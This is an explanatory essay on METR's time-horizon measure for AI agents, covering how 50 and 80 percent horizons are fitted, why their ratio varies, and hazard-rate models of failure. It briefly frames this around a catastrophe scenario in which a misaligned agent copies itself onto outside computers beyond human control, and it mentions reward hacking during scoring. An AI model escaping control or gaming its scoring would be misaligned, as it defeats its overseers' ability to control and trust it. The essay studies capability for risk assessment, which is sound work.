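# The gap between 50 percent and high-reliability time horizons for AI agents, and what it means for catastrophe scenarios

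## What a time horizon measures and how a success rate is chosen

An AI agent is a language model equipped with tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps. Its time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which the agent's predicted success rate equals a stated level. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) applied it to models going back to 2019 and found that the 50 percent time horizon had doubled about every seven months.

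A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 25 minutes at 80 percent. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes these figures from METR's report on the model. Newer models have much longer horizons, but GPT-5 is a clearer example because METR had plenty of tasks of the relevant lengths. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

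A catastrophe scenario is a described route by which misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, cause very large or irreversible harm. For example, an agent might copy itself onto outside computers and keep operating there beyond human control. Suppose one such scenario requires an agent to complete two-hour tasks. GPT-5's 50 percent time horizon was roughly that long, but its high-reliability horizon fell short by a factor of about five. Which horizon should we use to judge when the scenario becomes feasible?

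### How METR measures it

The procedure starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues used 170. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, from the HCAST suite, take from one minute to 30 hours; one nine-minute task is fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The last seven, from the RE-Bench suite, are machine learning research problems with eight hours allotted to each. METR later enlarged the collection to about 230 tasks. Its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

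Next, METR times people doing the tasks. For the first version, the timings came from more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. On the HCAST tasks, they worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Completion times are roughly log-normal, so a few people take many times longer than the rest, and an ordinary average would give their times too much weight. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. A researcher estimates the length of any task that has no successful timing (21 tasks in the first version).

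METR leaves failed human attempts out of the calculation. Of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, defends the choice in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). He argues that contractors may fail because they have never used a tool the task depends on, because they got bored, or because the pay scheme made it worthwhile to quit early and move on, and that such failures are not much evidence about the task. But leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If METR scored its contractors the way it scores agents, failures included, the contractors' own 50 percent horizon would be only about an hour and a half, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that accounting for the failed attempts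 raises the agents' horizons by 28 to 47 percent, while the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent in every variation tried.

This is fairly reassuring for the gap between success rates, because an error that multiplies every task's estimated length by the same factor also multiplies an agent's 50% and 80% horizons by that factor, so their ratio doesn't change. A factor that grows with task length would change the ratio, and the longest tasks have the fewest human timings.

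The agent then attempts every task several times. The original paper used about eight runs per task, and METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass threshold at roughly human performance, so an almost-finished solution counts the same as an abandoned one. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where an agent raises its score by exploiting the scoring code without doing the task.

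### From one curve to any success rate

What METR has at this point is a pile of passes and fails at different task lengths. To turn them into a horizon, it fits an S-shaped curve that predicts success from length. METR (2026), in a March post on its modelling assumptions, writes the curve as

p = σ(β(ln h50 − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task of length t, h50 is its 50% horizon, and the slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. When t equals h50, the expression inside σ is zero, so p is 50 percent. The fitting procedure treats each agent separately, finding the h50 and β that make its observed results most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

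The same equation is easier to think about in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h50/t)^β.

Each doubling of task length divides the odds by 2^β. To get the horizon at some other success rate, fix p and solve for t:

hp = h50 · (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1 and the formula returns h50. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, which gives

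h80 = h50 · (1/4)^(1/β), and therefore h50/h80 = 4^(1/β).

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon depends only on the slope. The 50% horizon is twice as long as the 80% horizon when the slope is 2, four times as long when it is 1, and sixteen times as long when it is one half.

GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes and its 80% horizon is 25 minutes, a ratio of about 5.5, which implies a slope of roughly 0.8. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds of success by a little over 40 percent. The curve predicts that GPT-5 completes about two thirds of one-hour tasks and about a quarter of eight-hour ones. Because the curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, GPT-5 should succeed one time in five on tasks of around twelve and a half hours, about 5.5 times its 50% horizon. For anyone worried about an agent that needs to succeed only occasionally, these low success rates matter at least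 as much as the high ones.

An agent's horizons at every success rate come from a curve with only two fitted parameters. That is too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, according to a January post on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026). The extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks, even if the agent has not become worse at them.

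The curve also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty for the AI systems barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises at a nearly steady rate elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the predicted success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

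### Why 50 percent

The argument for using a 50 percent success rate is that a given amount of data estimates the horizon most precisely at that level. Kwa and colleagues adapted their model from item response theory, a set of methods that psychologists use to score tests. In its simplest form, the theory defines a test-taker's ability as the difficulty of a question they have an even chance of answering correctly. The corresponding number for an agent is h50, which the fit estimates directly, along with the slope. Calculating a horizon at any other success rate also requires the slope, so any error in the slope affects the result.

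Sampling error is another reason to use 50 percent. If METR had n independent attempts at tasks of exactly the right length and already knew the slope, the standard error of the logarithm of the horizon would be about 1/(β√(n·p(1 − p))). This is smallest at p = 0.5, where p(1 − p) is largest. At 80 percent the error is a quarter larger, which is tolerable, and at 99 percent it is about five times larger. Estimates at very high success rates also cannot tolerate label noise, meaning tasks that are broken, unfair or wrongly scored, because a handful of bad tasks can then outnumber the agent's real failures. This is a large part of why nobody has published a trustworthy 99 percent horizon for these agents.

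In a March post, METR refit the results for Claude Opus 4.6 with a range of other reasonable curves. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is therefore less sensitive to the choice of curve, though by a smaller margin than one might expect, and neither estimate is reliable for a model near the limit of the task suite.

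Kwa and colleagues computed the 80% horizon as a robustness check, to see whether their choice of 50 percent had affected the long-run trend. It had not. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, although the 80% horizons were several times shorter. The January post calls the 80 percent figure "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". METR now plots the two side by side, but nobody chose 80 percent by working out what success rate real uses require, so the 80% horizon does not necessarily show how long a task an agent can do dependably enough for real use.

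Being easy to estimate does not make 50 percent the right level for a question about harm. Kwa and colleagues come closest to connecting that level to harm when they forecast the arrival of agents with a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They say they cannot rule out that such a system, even at 50 percent reliability, would be transformative and perhaps capable of catastrophic harm. They give reasons for choosing one month, such as that a new employee takes about that long to start being useful. For 50 percent, they say only that they cannot rule the possibility out, which is reasonable given the uncertainty but does not establish that 50 percent reliability is either sufficient or necessary.

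### Two misreadings

A time horizon measures how hard a task an AI agent can manage, with difficulty measured by how long the task takes a human. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a human two hours. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions and often write working code in one go. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review considers METR's time-horizon plot often misinterpreted, and METR has spent some effort correcting misreadings. The most common one is that a two-hour horizon means the agent can work on its own for two hours.

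A task's length is the time it takes a competent person who has never seen the project before. When Kwa and colleagues tested real issues from one of their own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. The task also has to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

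The other mistake is to treat the horizon as the length of work one can safely hand over to an agent. By definition, an agent fails half the time at its 50% horizon (which could mean half of the tasks or half of the attempts at each), and GPT-5 would still fail about a third of one-hour tasks. According to the January post, some work where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot needs a success rate of 98 percent or more to be worth automating. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work automated, according to the post, because an agent that needs rescuing half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each rescue will take longer.

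The 80% horizon only partly solves the problem. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on the measure, calls it more useful than the 50% horizon for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. That seems right, but one unreviewed failure in five is still a lot for most purposes. Kwa and colleagues also note that very few of the tasks used to measure the horizon penalize a single mistake, whereas one blunder can lose a chess game. An agent's success rate could be well below what the curve predicts for a task of the same length if a single error means failure.

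## How large the measured gap between 50 and 80 percent is

When Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in 2025, the 80 percent horizons of the models they tested were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons. In February 2026 METR published horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 of 14 hours 30 minutes at 50 percent and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 percent, a factor of nearly 14. Most of this apparent widening comes from how METR fitted the curve, rather than from agents' reliability falling further behind their ability to do long tasks.

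### The published figures

The table lists the horizon ratio, which is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon, for several leading models. Most of the 50% horizons and their 95% intervals come from METR's release note for Time Horizon 1.1, the enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The note gives intervals only for the 50% horizons, and the 80% figures below have none. The 80% figures for o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 come from tdo's thread. Those for the other two 2025 models appear in Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical critique on LessWrong. Thomas Kwa of METR supplied the Claude Opus 4.5 figure in a comment there.

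| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | original | 56 min (29 min to 1 h 34 min) | about 15 min | about 4 |
| o3 | original | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 20 min | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | original | 1 h 26 min (44 min to 2 h 24 min) | 20 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | original | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 25 min | 5.5 |
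| Claude Opus 4.5 | enlarged | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | 42 min | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first published | enlarged | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | enlarged | 11 h 59 min (5.3 to 66 h) | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |

The table changes task suites partway down, which affects the measured horizons. When METR remeasured GPT-5 on the enlarged suite, its 50% horizon rose by 55 percent, to 3 hours 34 minutes. Dividing that by the old 80% horizon of 25 minutes would give a ratio of 8.6, making GPT-5 seem to have become less dependable even though the model had not changed.

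Earlier models also had ratios as wide as Claude Opus 4.5's, so the ratio did not rise steadily before 2026. On the enlarged suite, METR estimated the original GPT-4's 50 percent horizon at about 3.5 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at about 37 seconds, a ratio of about 6. For Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, the estimates were about 4 minutes and 29 seconds, a ratio of about 8.

The uncertainty in the estimates is large compared with these differences. METR's January note gives Claude Opus 4.5's original estimate as 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are a bit more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

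### Why the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 fell

METR's March post used Claude Opus 4.6 as its main test case. The model's 50% horizon was the closest of any model's to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, so its curve depended more on modelling assumptions and less on data than the other models' curves did.

The first problem was a mistake in METR's code. Until 3 March 2026, the code scored each possible slope and horizon by how likely they made the results, then subtracted a penalty equal to the square of the slope (regularization). This favored flatter curves, which give wider ratios. Removing the penalty cut Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes and, judging by the percentages in the March post, raised its 80% horizon from 1 hour 3 minutes to about 1 hour 10 minutes. The ratio fell from about 14 to about 10. The penalty had also lowered the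 80% horizons of earlier models, so their ratios in the table are probably somewhat too wide as well.

Failures on very short tasks flatten the curve in much the same way. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on tasks of a minute or two, but agents occasionally fail them, and the fitting procedure gives confident errors a large penalty. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9 percent success adds as much penalty as ten failures where it predicted 50 percent (ln 0.001 ≈ −6.9 and ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69). The easiest way to reduce that penalty is to flatten the whole curve, including the part that covers tasks of many hours.

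To test how much failures on short tasks affect the horizons, METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the edited results are strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon dropped from about 10 to a little over 4. More than half of the gap between them therefore depended on failures at tasks far shorter than either horizon.

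Little data constrains the curve for long tasks. The enlarged suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours, and METR has human timings for just five of the 31. The original suite had few tasks even in the middle of the range, with 14 between one and four hours by the count in *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025). The best models' horizons moved through that range during 2025.

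A few tasks can therefore change the result substantially. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the total, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came mainly from four machine learning research problems on which the model did far better than its predecessor. On one of them, the success rate had risen from zero to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. With only two parameters, the curve cannot both allow for occasional failures on two-minute tasks and drop steeply after ten hours.

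### What noisy task lengths do

The remaining cause is error in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that the factor is about 4 when nobody finished the task and a researcher estimated its length.

If METR lists a four-hour task as taking one hour, an agent's failures on it count as failures at one hour, where the agent would normally do well. Listing a one-hour task at four hours adds easy successes at the long end. Both errors flatten the curve of success rate against task length. Noise in the listed times lowers the 80 percent horizon because the first kind of error has a larger effect there, where the success rate has more room to fall than to rise. Noise also raises the 50 percent horizon of the strongest models, because the longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, just as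 the highest scores in any noisy test are partly luck.

METR tried to undo this with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It added more random error to the task lengths, refitted the curve 200 times at each level of added error, and recorded how the horizons changed. It then extended the trend back to zero error. The table below shows the adjusted horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, with their ratio in the last column.

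| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5 percent | 7 h 4 min | 1 h 25 min | 5.0 |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 5.5 |

The Weibull curve, which the next section explains, comes from the statistics of survival times. Using only private tasks shortens all the horizons and gives ratios between about 4.3 and 5.3.

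These numbers agree more closely than their uncertainty justifies. When METR added about as much error to the task lengths as it thinks they already contain, Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150 percent. Extrapolating such a loose trend backwards gives a rough central estimate. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis used a different method to account for the uncertainty in human times, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent.

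Comparing Claude Opus 4.6's adjusted ratio with the unadjusted ratios of older models would also be unfair. METR's adjustment hardly changes the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it consistently raises their 80% horizons. If it raises GPT-5's by 20 percent, METR's rough estimate of the effect, GPT-5's ratio falls from 5.5 to about 4.6. The ratio may therefore really have grown between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but only from between 4 and 5 to between 5 and 6, which is too small a change to detect with this many tasks.

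### One slope for every model

The March post includes a more direct test of whether the gap differs between models. METR normally gives each model its own slope, and therefore its own ratio, but for this test it also fitted a version in which all models share one slope. It compared the two versions by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curves to the rest, and scoring the predictions for the missing family.

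The curve with a shared slope did best of all those METR tried on both error measures. When METR instead moved the individual slopes part of the way towards their average, predictions kept improving as the slopes got closer to it. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with a different way of splitting the tasks and twelve scoring measures, and the shared slope did best on eleven.

If all models share one slope, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon is the same for each of them. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that the shared slope METR found is about 0.84, which makes the ratio a little over 5. With the shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has about the same ratio before any adjustment for noise, because the noise moves both of its horizons by 6 percent.

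The models may still have different slopes. A simpler curve also predicts better when there are too few tasks to estimate the differences between models, and the scores pool all the models, so they could hide a real change in the newest one or two. But the claim that the gap tripled between 2025 and early 2026 relies on slopes fitted to each model separately, which make predictions worse. The better default is that the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon for all of these models, though the ratio for a particular model could be anywhere from a quarter to a tenth.

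### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

A shared slope gives every model the same ratio between its 50 and 80 percent horizons only if difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so the ratio depends on where a model's horizons fall in the range of task lengths.

Their simpler model replaces the logarithm of task length with a flexible curve f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI and is the same for all the systems:

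ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(t).

Here α is the system's ability. The left side is zero at a 50 percent success rate and ln 4 at 80 percent, so

f(h50) − f(h80) = ln 4/β.

The two horizons are now a fixed amount of difficulty apart. The number of minutes between them depends on how steep f is over that range.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose difficulty rises by one unit each time task length doubles, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it stays flat, and suppose the 50% and 80% horizons are two units apart. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours, a ratio of 4. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, difficulty falls by one unit between one hour and 30 minutes, stays the same down to 2 minutes, and falls by the second unit between 2 minutes and 1 minute. Its 80% horizon is therefore 1 minute, a ratio of 60, although it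 is no more erratic than the first agent. The real curve is not perfectly flat in that range, so the real distortion is smaller, but it still raises the ratio.

The flat stretch matters most for the ratios of models from late 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, because their 50% horizons were above it and their 80% horizons were inside it. Claude Opus 4.6 has both horizons above 30 minutes, so the flat stretch should have little effect on its ratio. Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly match the ordinary logistic curve for the strongest systems in the data.

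Both of Nguyen and Fithian's flexible-curve models predicted better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all twelve measures, including those that score the 80% horizon specifically. Much of the gain came from systems with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. METR had tried flexible curves earlier without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each AI system. The flat stretch looks real, but it may be a peculiarity of this collection of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which calculates 50% and 80% horizons for a set of mathematical programming puzzles, notes that such horizons summarize one benchmark and depend on the human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts.

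Nguyen and Fithian also warn that task difficulty may not rise steadily beyond 30 hours. If it levels off again, the ratio would widen again for agents whose time horizons fall in that range.

### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

Moss argued that METR's 80 percent horizons overstate what models can do by roughly a factor of ten. He starts from the fact that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, which makes "80 percent success at one hour" ambiguous. It could mean that the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on a one-hour task of average difficulty, which Moss calls the typical horizon, or that it has an 80 percent chance on a one-hour task picked at random, which he calls the marginal horizon.

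The second definition, which requires an average of 80 percent across all tasks of a given length, is harder to meet. Suppose an agent attempts ten one-hour tasks. It has an 80 percent chance on the six of average difficulty, 10 percent on two much harder ones, and 97 percent on two much easier ones. Its average is 69 percent, because its chance on an easy task can be at most 20 points above 80 percent, while its chance on a hard task can be up to 80 points below. At a success rate of 50 percent, the easy and hard tasks offset each other, so the two definitions give the same horizon.

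Moss fitted a model in which each task has its own difficulty and found a very large spread. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal 80% horizon was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. For the best models available in early 2026, the marginal horizon was about 6 minutes. Moss is right that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, since nobody knows in advance whether a task is unusually hard for its length. He originally claimed that METR had been publishing something close to the typical horizon.

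Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits the curve to every run on every task of a given length, including hard tasks, so failures on those tasks already flatten the curve. METR does not calculate an average difficulty for each length, so it cannot produce a typical horizon. Moss conceded that he was wrong to call METR's figure typical, but he still doubted that it matches the marginal definition exactly.

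The estimates still differed. For Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's model gave a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of 5, while METR's figure was 42. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model that also used the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's. He suspected that his results differed from Moss's because of tasks whose length a researcher had estimated. Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which inflates the spread and lowers the marginal horizon. Barry handled those tasks separately. Moss agreed that this could explain the difference between their results, and added that estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on prior assumptions.

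Barry's explanation seems right, and METR's March results support it. One of METR's alternative fits assumes no particular shape and just smooths the success rates of tasks with similar lengths, which is about as close as one can get to measuring the marginal horizon directly. This fit put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at a little over an hour. If the best models had had a marginal horizon of 5 or 6 minutes shortly before, they would have been failing more than a fifth of tasks well under an hour long, and Claude Opus 4.6 would have had to improve on them about tenfold.

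METR's published 80% horizons are more likely to be too short than too long, because most of the errors METR found shorten them. Noise in the task lengths lowers the 80% horizon by about a fifth, and fitting some reasonable alternative curves doubles it for recent models.

### The newest models, and agents at work

The task suite behind all these figures is too easy to reliably measure models released since the spring of 2026. METR (2026) already called the enlarged suite nearly saturated in its February progress report. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page of current measurements in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite's tasks. If a model's 50% horizon is above 16 hours, the ratio of its 50% to its 80% horizon is therefore unreliable too, even if the 80% horizon is well within the suite's range.

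The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues should help estimate the slope more precisely, but they are harder to time, so the noise may just shift to longer task lengths. The update also covers work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. A horizon ratio measured on automatically scored programming tasks is a poor guide to that kind of work.

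Records of agents doing real work suggest a wider gap than the task suite does. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, cites OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents, and says the agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, infers an 80% horizon from the same report, and his published comparisons put it at about 12 minutes. He puts Google's equivalent at about 9 minutes. If a logistic curve connects the two OpenAI figures, the agents' 50% horizon is a little over two hours, or about 11 times the 80% horizon. That ratio is twice what the shared slope gives on METR's tasks.

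Naam's own conclusion is about how long the horizons are. He estimates that METR's 80% horizon for the best models would have been 26.7 hours in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. He extrapolated that figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. When he compares estimates for the same models, the ratio falls to 33. Part of the remaining gap reflects the difference between tidy benchmark tasks and ordinary work, which METR has never claimed to measure.

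The variety of the work probably explains the wider ratio. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. A pool that mixes such different jobs will contain short tasks that agents often fail and long ones they usually complete, which makes the curve flatter than it would be for either kind of job alone.

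## Why success falls as tasks get longer

If an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the length of its 99% horizon depends on the shape of the rest of the curve. Choosing a shape means making a claim about why agents fail. Every extra hour of work may carry the same risk of failure, most of the risk may come near the start, or mistakes may accumulate until the attempt fails.

Survival analysis, the statistics medical researchers use to study how long patients live, expresses these possibilities through the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of time given no failure so far. For an AI agent, time again means how long the task takes a human. The hazard rate can stay constant, fall or rise over a task, and each case implies a different horizon ratio.

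### Constant hazard

Toby Ord proposed the simplest explanation for why agents fail more often at longer tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). In his model, a task is a chain of steps, and failing any one of them ends the attempt. If the steps are independent and equally hard, doubling the length of the task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work therefore has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Dividing the task more finely doesn't change the result, because six 10-minute steps carry the same total risk as one 60-minute step.

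This is the law of radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h50).

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

hp = h50 · ln(1/p)/ln 2.

For 80 percent reliability, ln(1/0.8) is 0.223 and ln 2 is 0.693, so h80 is 0.322 times h50, or about h50/3.1. Three consecutive stretches, each with an 80 percent chance of success, accordingly have about a 50 percent chance together (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). For 99 percent, ln(1/0.99) is 0.01005, so h99 is about h50/69. The 99.9 percent horizon is about h50/693, and each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. The half-life alone determines every horizon, so there is no separate slope to estimate.

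Ord drew exponential curves over Kwa and colleagues' charts for six agents. The exponential curves have one parameter and the logistic curves have two, but they fit about equally well overall, with the exponential better for some agents and worse for others. Ord did not run a formal statistical comparison, and he offered constant hazard as a sensible default rather than an exact law.

The measured gap is larger than this account predicts. Ord had figures for only one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose ratio was about 4, and he reasonably attributed the difference from the predicted 3.1 to noise. But the ratios METR has since published for leading models are all 4 or more, and the slope that best fits all models together gives a ratio of a little over 5. If the true ratio were 3.1, noise should have put some of the estimates below it.

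Assuming a constant hazard rate also underestimates success on long tasks. With a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5 should complete 9 percent of eight-hour tasks, but METR's fitted curve gives about a quarter. Ord noticed a similar mismatch for METR's human contractors, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would complete 6 percent of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 percent. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human curve might pool people of different ability.

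### Declining hazard

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refit METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter than the exponential:

p = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s stretches or shrinks the whole curve and the shape parameter k controls how the hazard rate changes. When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. When k is below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1 it rises. The horizon ratio is the constant-hazard ratio raised to the power 1/k:

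h50/hp = (ln 2/ln(1/p))^(1/k).

The table below gives the ratios for a few values of k.

| Shape parameter k | Hazard | h50/h80 | h50/h99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | rising | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| 1 | constant | 3.1 | 69 |
| 0.9 | declining | 3.5 | 110 |
| 0.6 | declining | 6.6 | 1,160 |
| 0.37 | declining | 21 | 93,000 |

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for the human contractors. These estimates imply that the risk of failure is highest early in a task and then falls, probably because an agent that gets through the early part has understood the problem and found tools that work. Hamilton found no link between k and model size. Better models had lower hazard throughout, but their hazard did not decline any faster over the course of a task.

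This result led Ord to give up the half-life curve in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better. A k below 1 means that agents do better than a half-life predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones, which makes the 99% horizon shorter than he had originally thought.

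Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, human-like k because its 50% horizon was excellent but its 80% horizon was ordinary. Its k was instead similar to other models', while its scale parameter was human-like. Ord suspected that there is too little data on any single model, which fits with how much METR's estimates move when a few tasks change.

Halving the hazard rate doubles every time horizon only if the hazard is constant, so an argument in the web version of Ord's earlier half-life essay also needs adjusting. He wrote that if horizons at every success rate double every seven months, the hazard rate must be halving every seven months at all points in a task, whatever the shape of the curve. If k is 0.6, halving the hazard rate everywhere would make every horizon 2^(1/0.6), or 3.2, times as long. Doubling every horizon would require the hazard to fall by only about a third.

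The human figure shows that these curves can give unrealistic results at the extremes. If k is 0.37 and the contractors' 50% horizon is an hour and a half, their 99% horizon is less than a tenth of a second, and nobody is that unreliable. Failures from boredom or unfamiliar tools can happen on tasks of any length. They lower success on short tasks, which flattens the curve and reduces k. These failures may explain part of why people appear less likely to fail the longer they work on a task.

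The fitted k may not show how the risk of failure changes during an attempt, because none of these fits uses the moment at which an agent went wrong. They compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks. Pooling easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to decline even if it is constant within each task, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote.

### Rising hazard

One way around this is to take a single kind of task and make it longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a language model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

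All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. Mistakes carried over from earlier turns don't fully explain this decline, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

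To find the cause, they rewrote the models' chat histories. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy on turn 100 was still lower than on turn 1, which they attributed to the length of the text. Inserting wrong answers lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and the plausible continuation of a transcript full of mistakes may be another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but inserted errors still lowered their accuracy.

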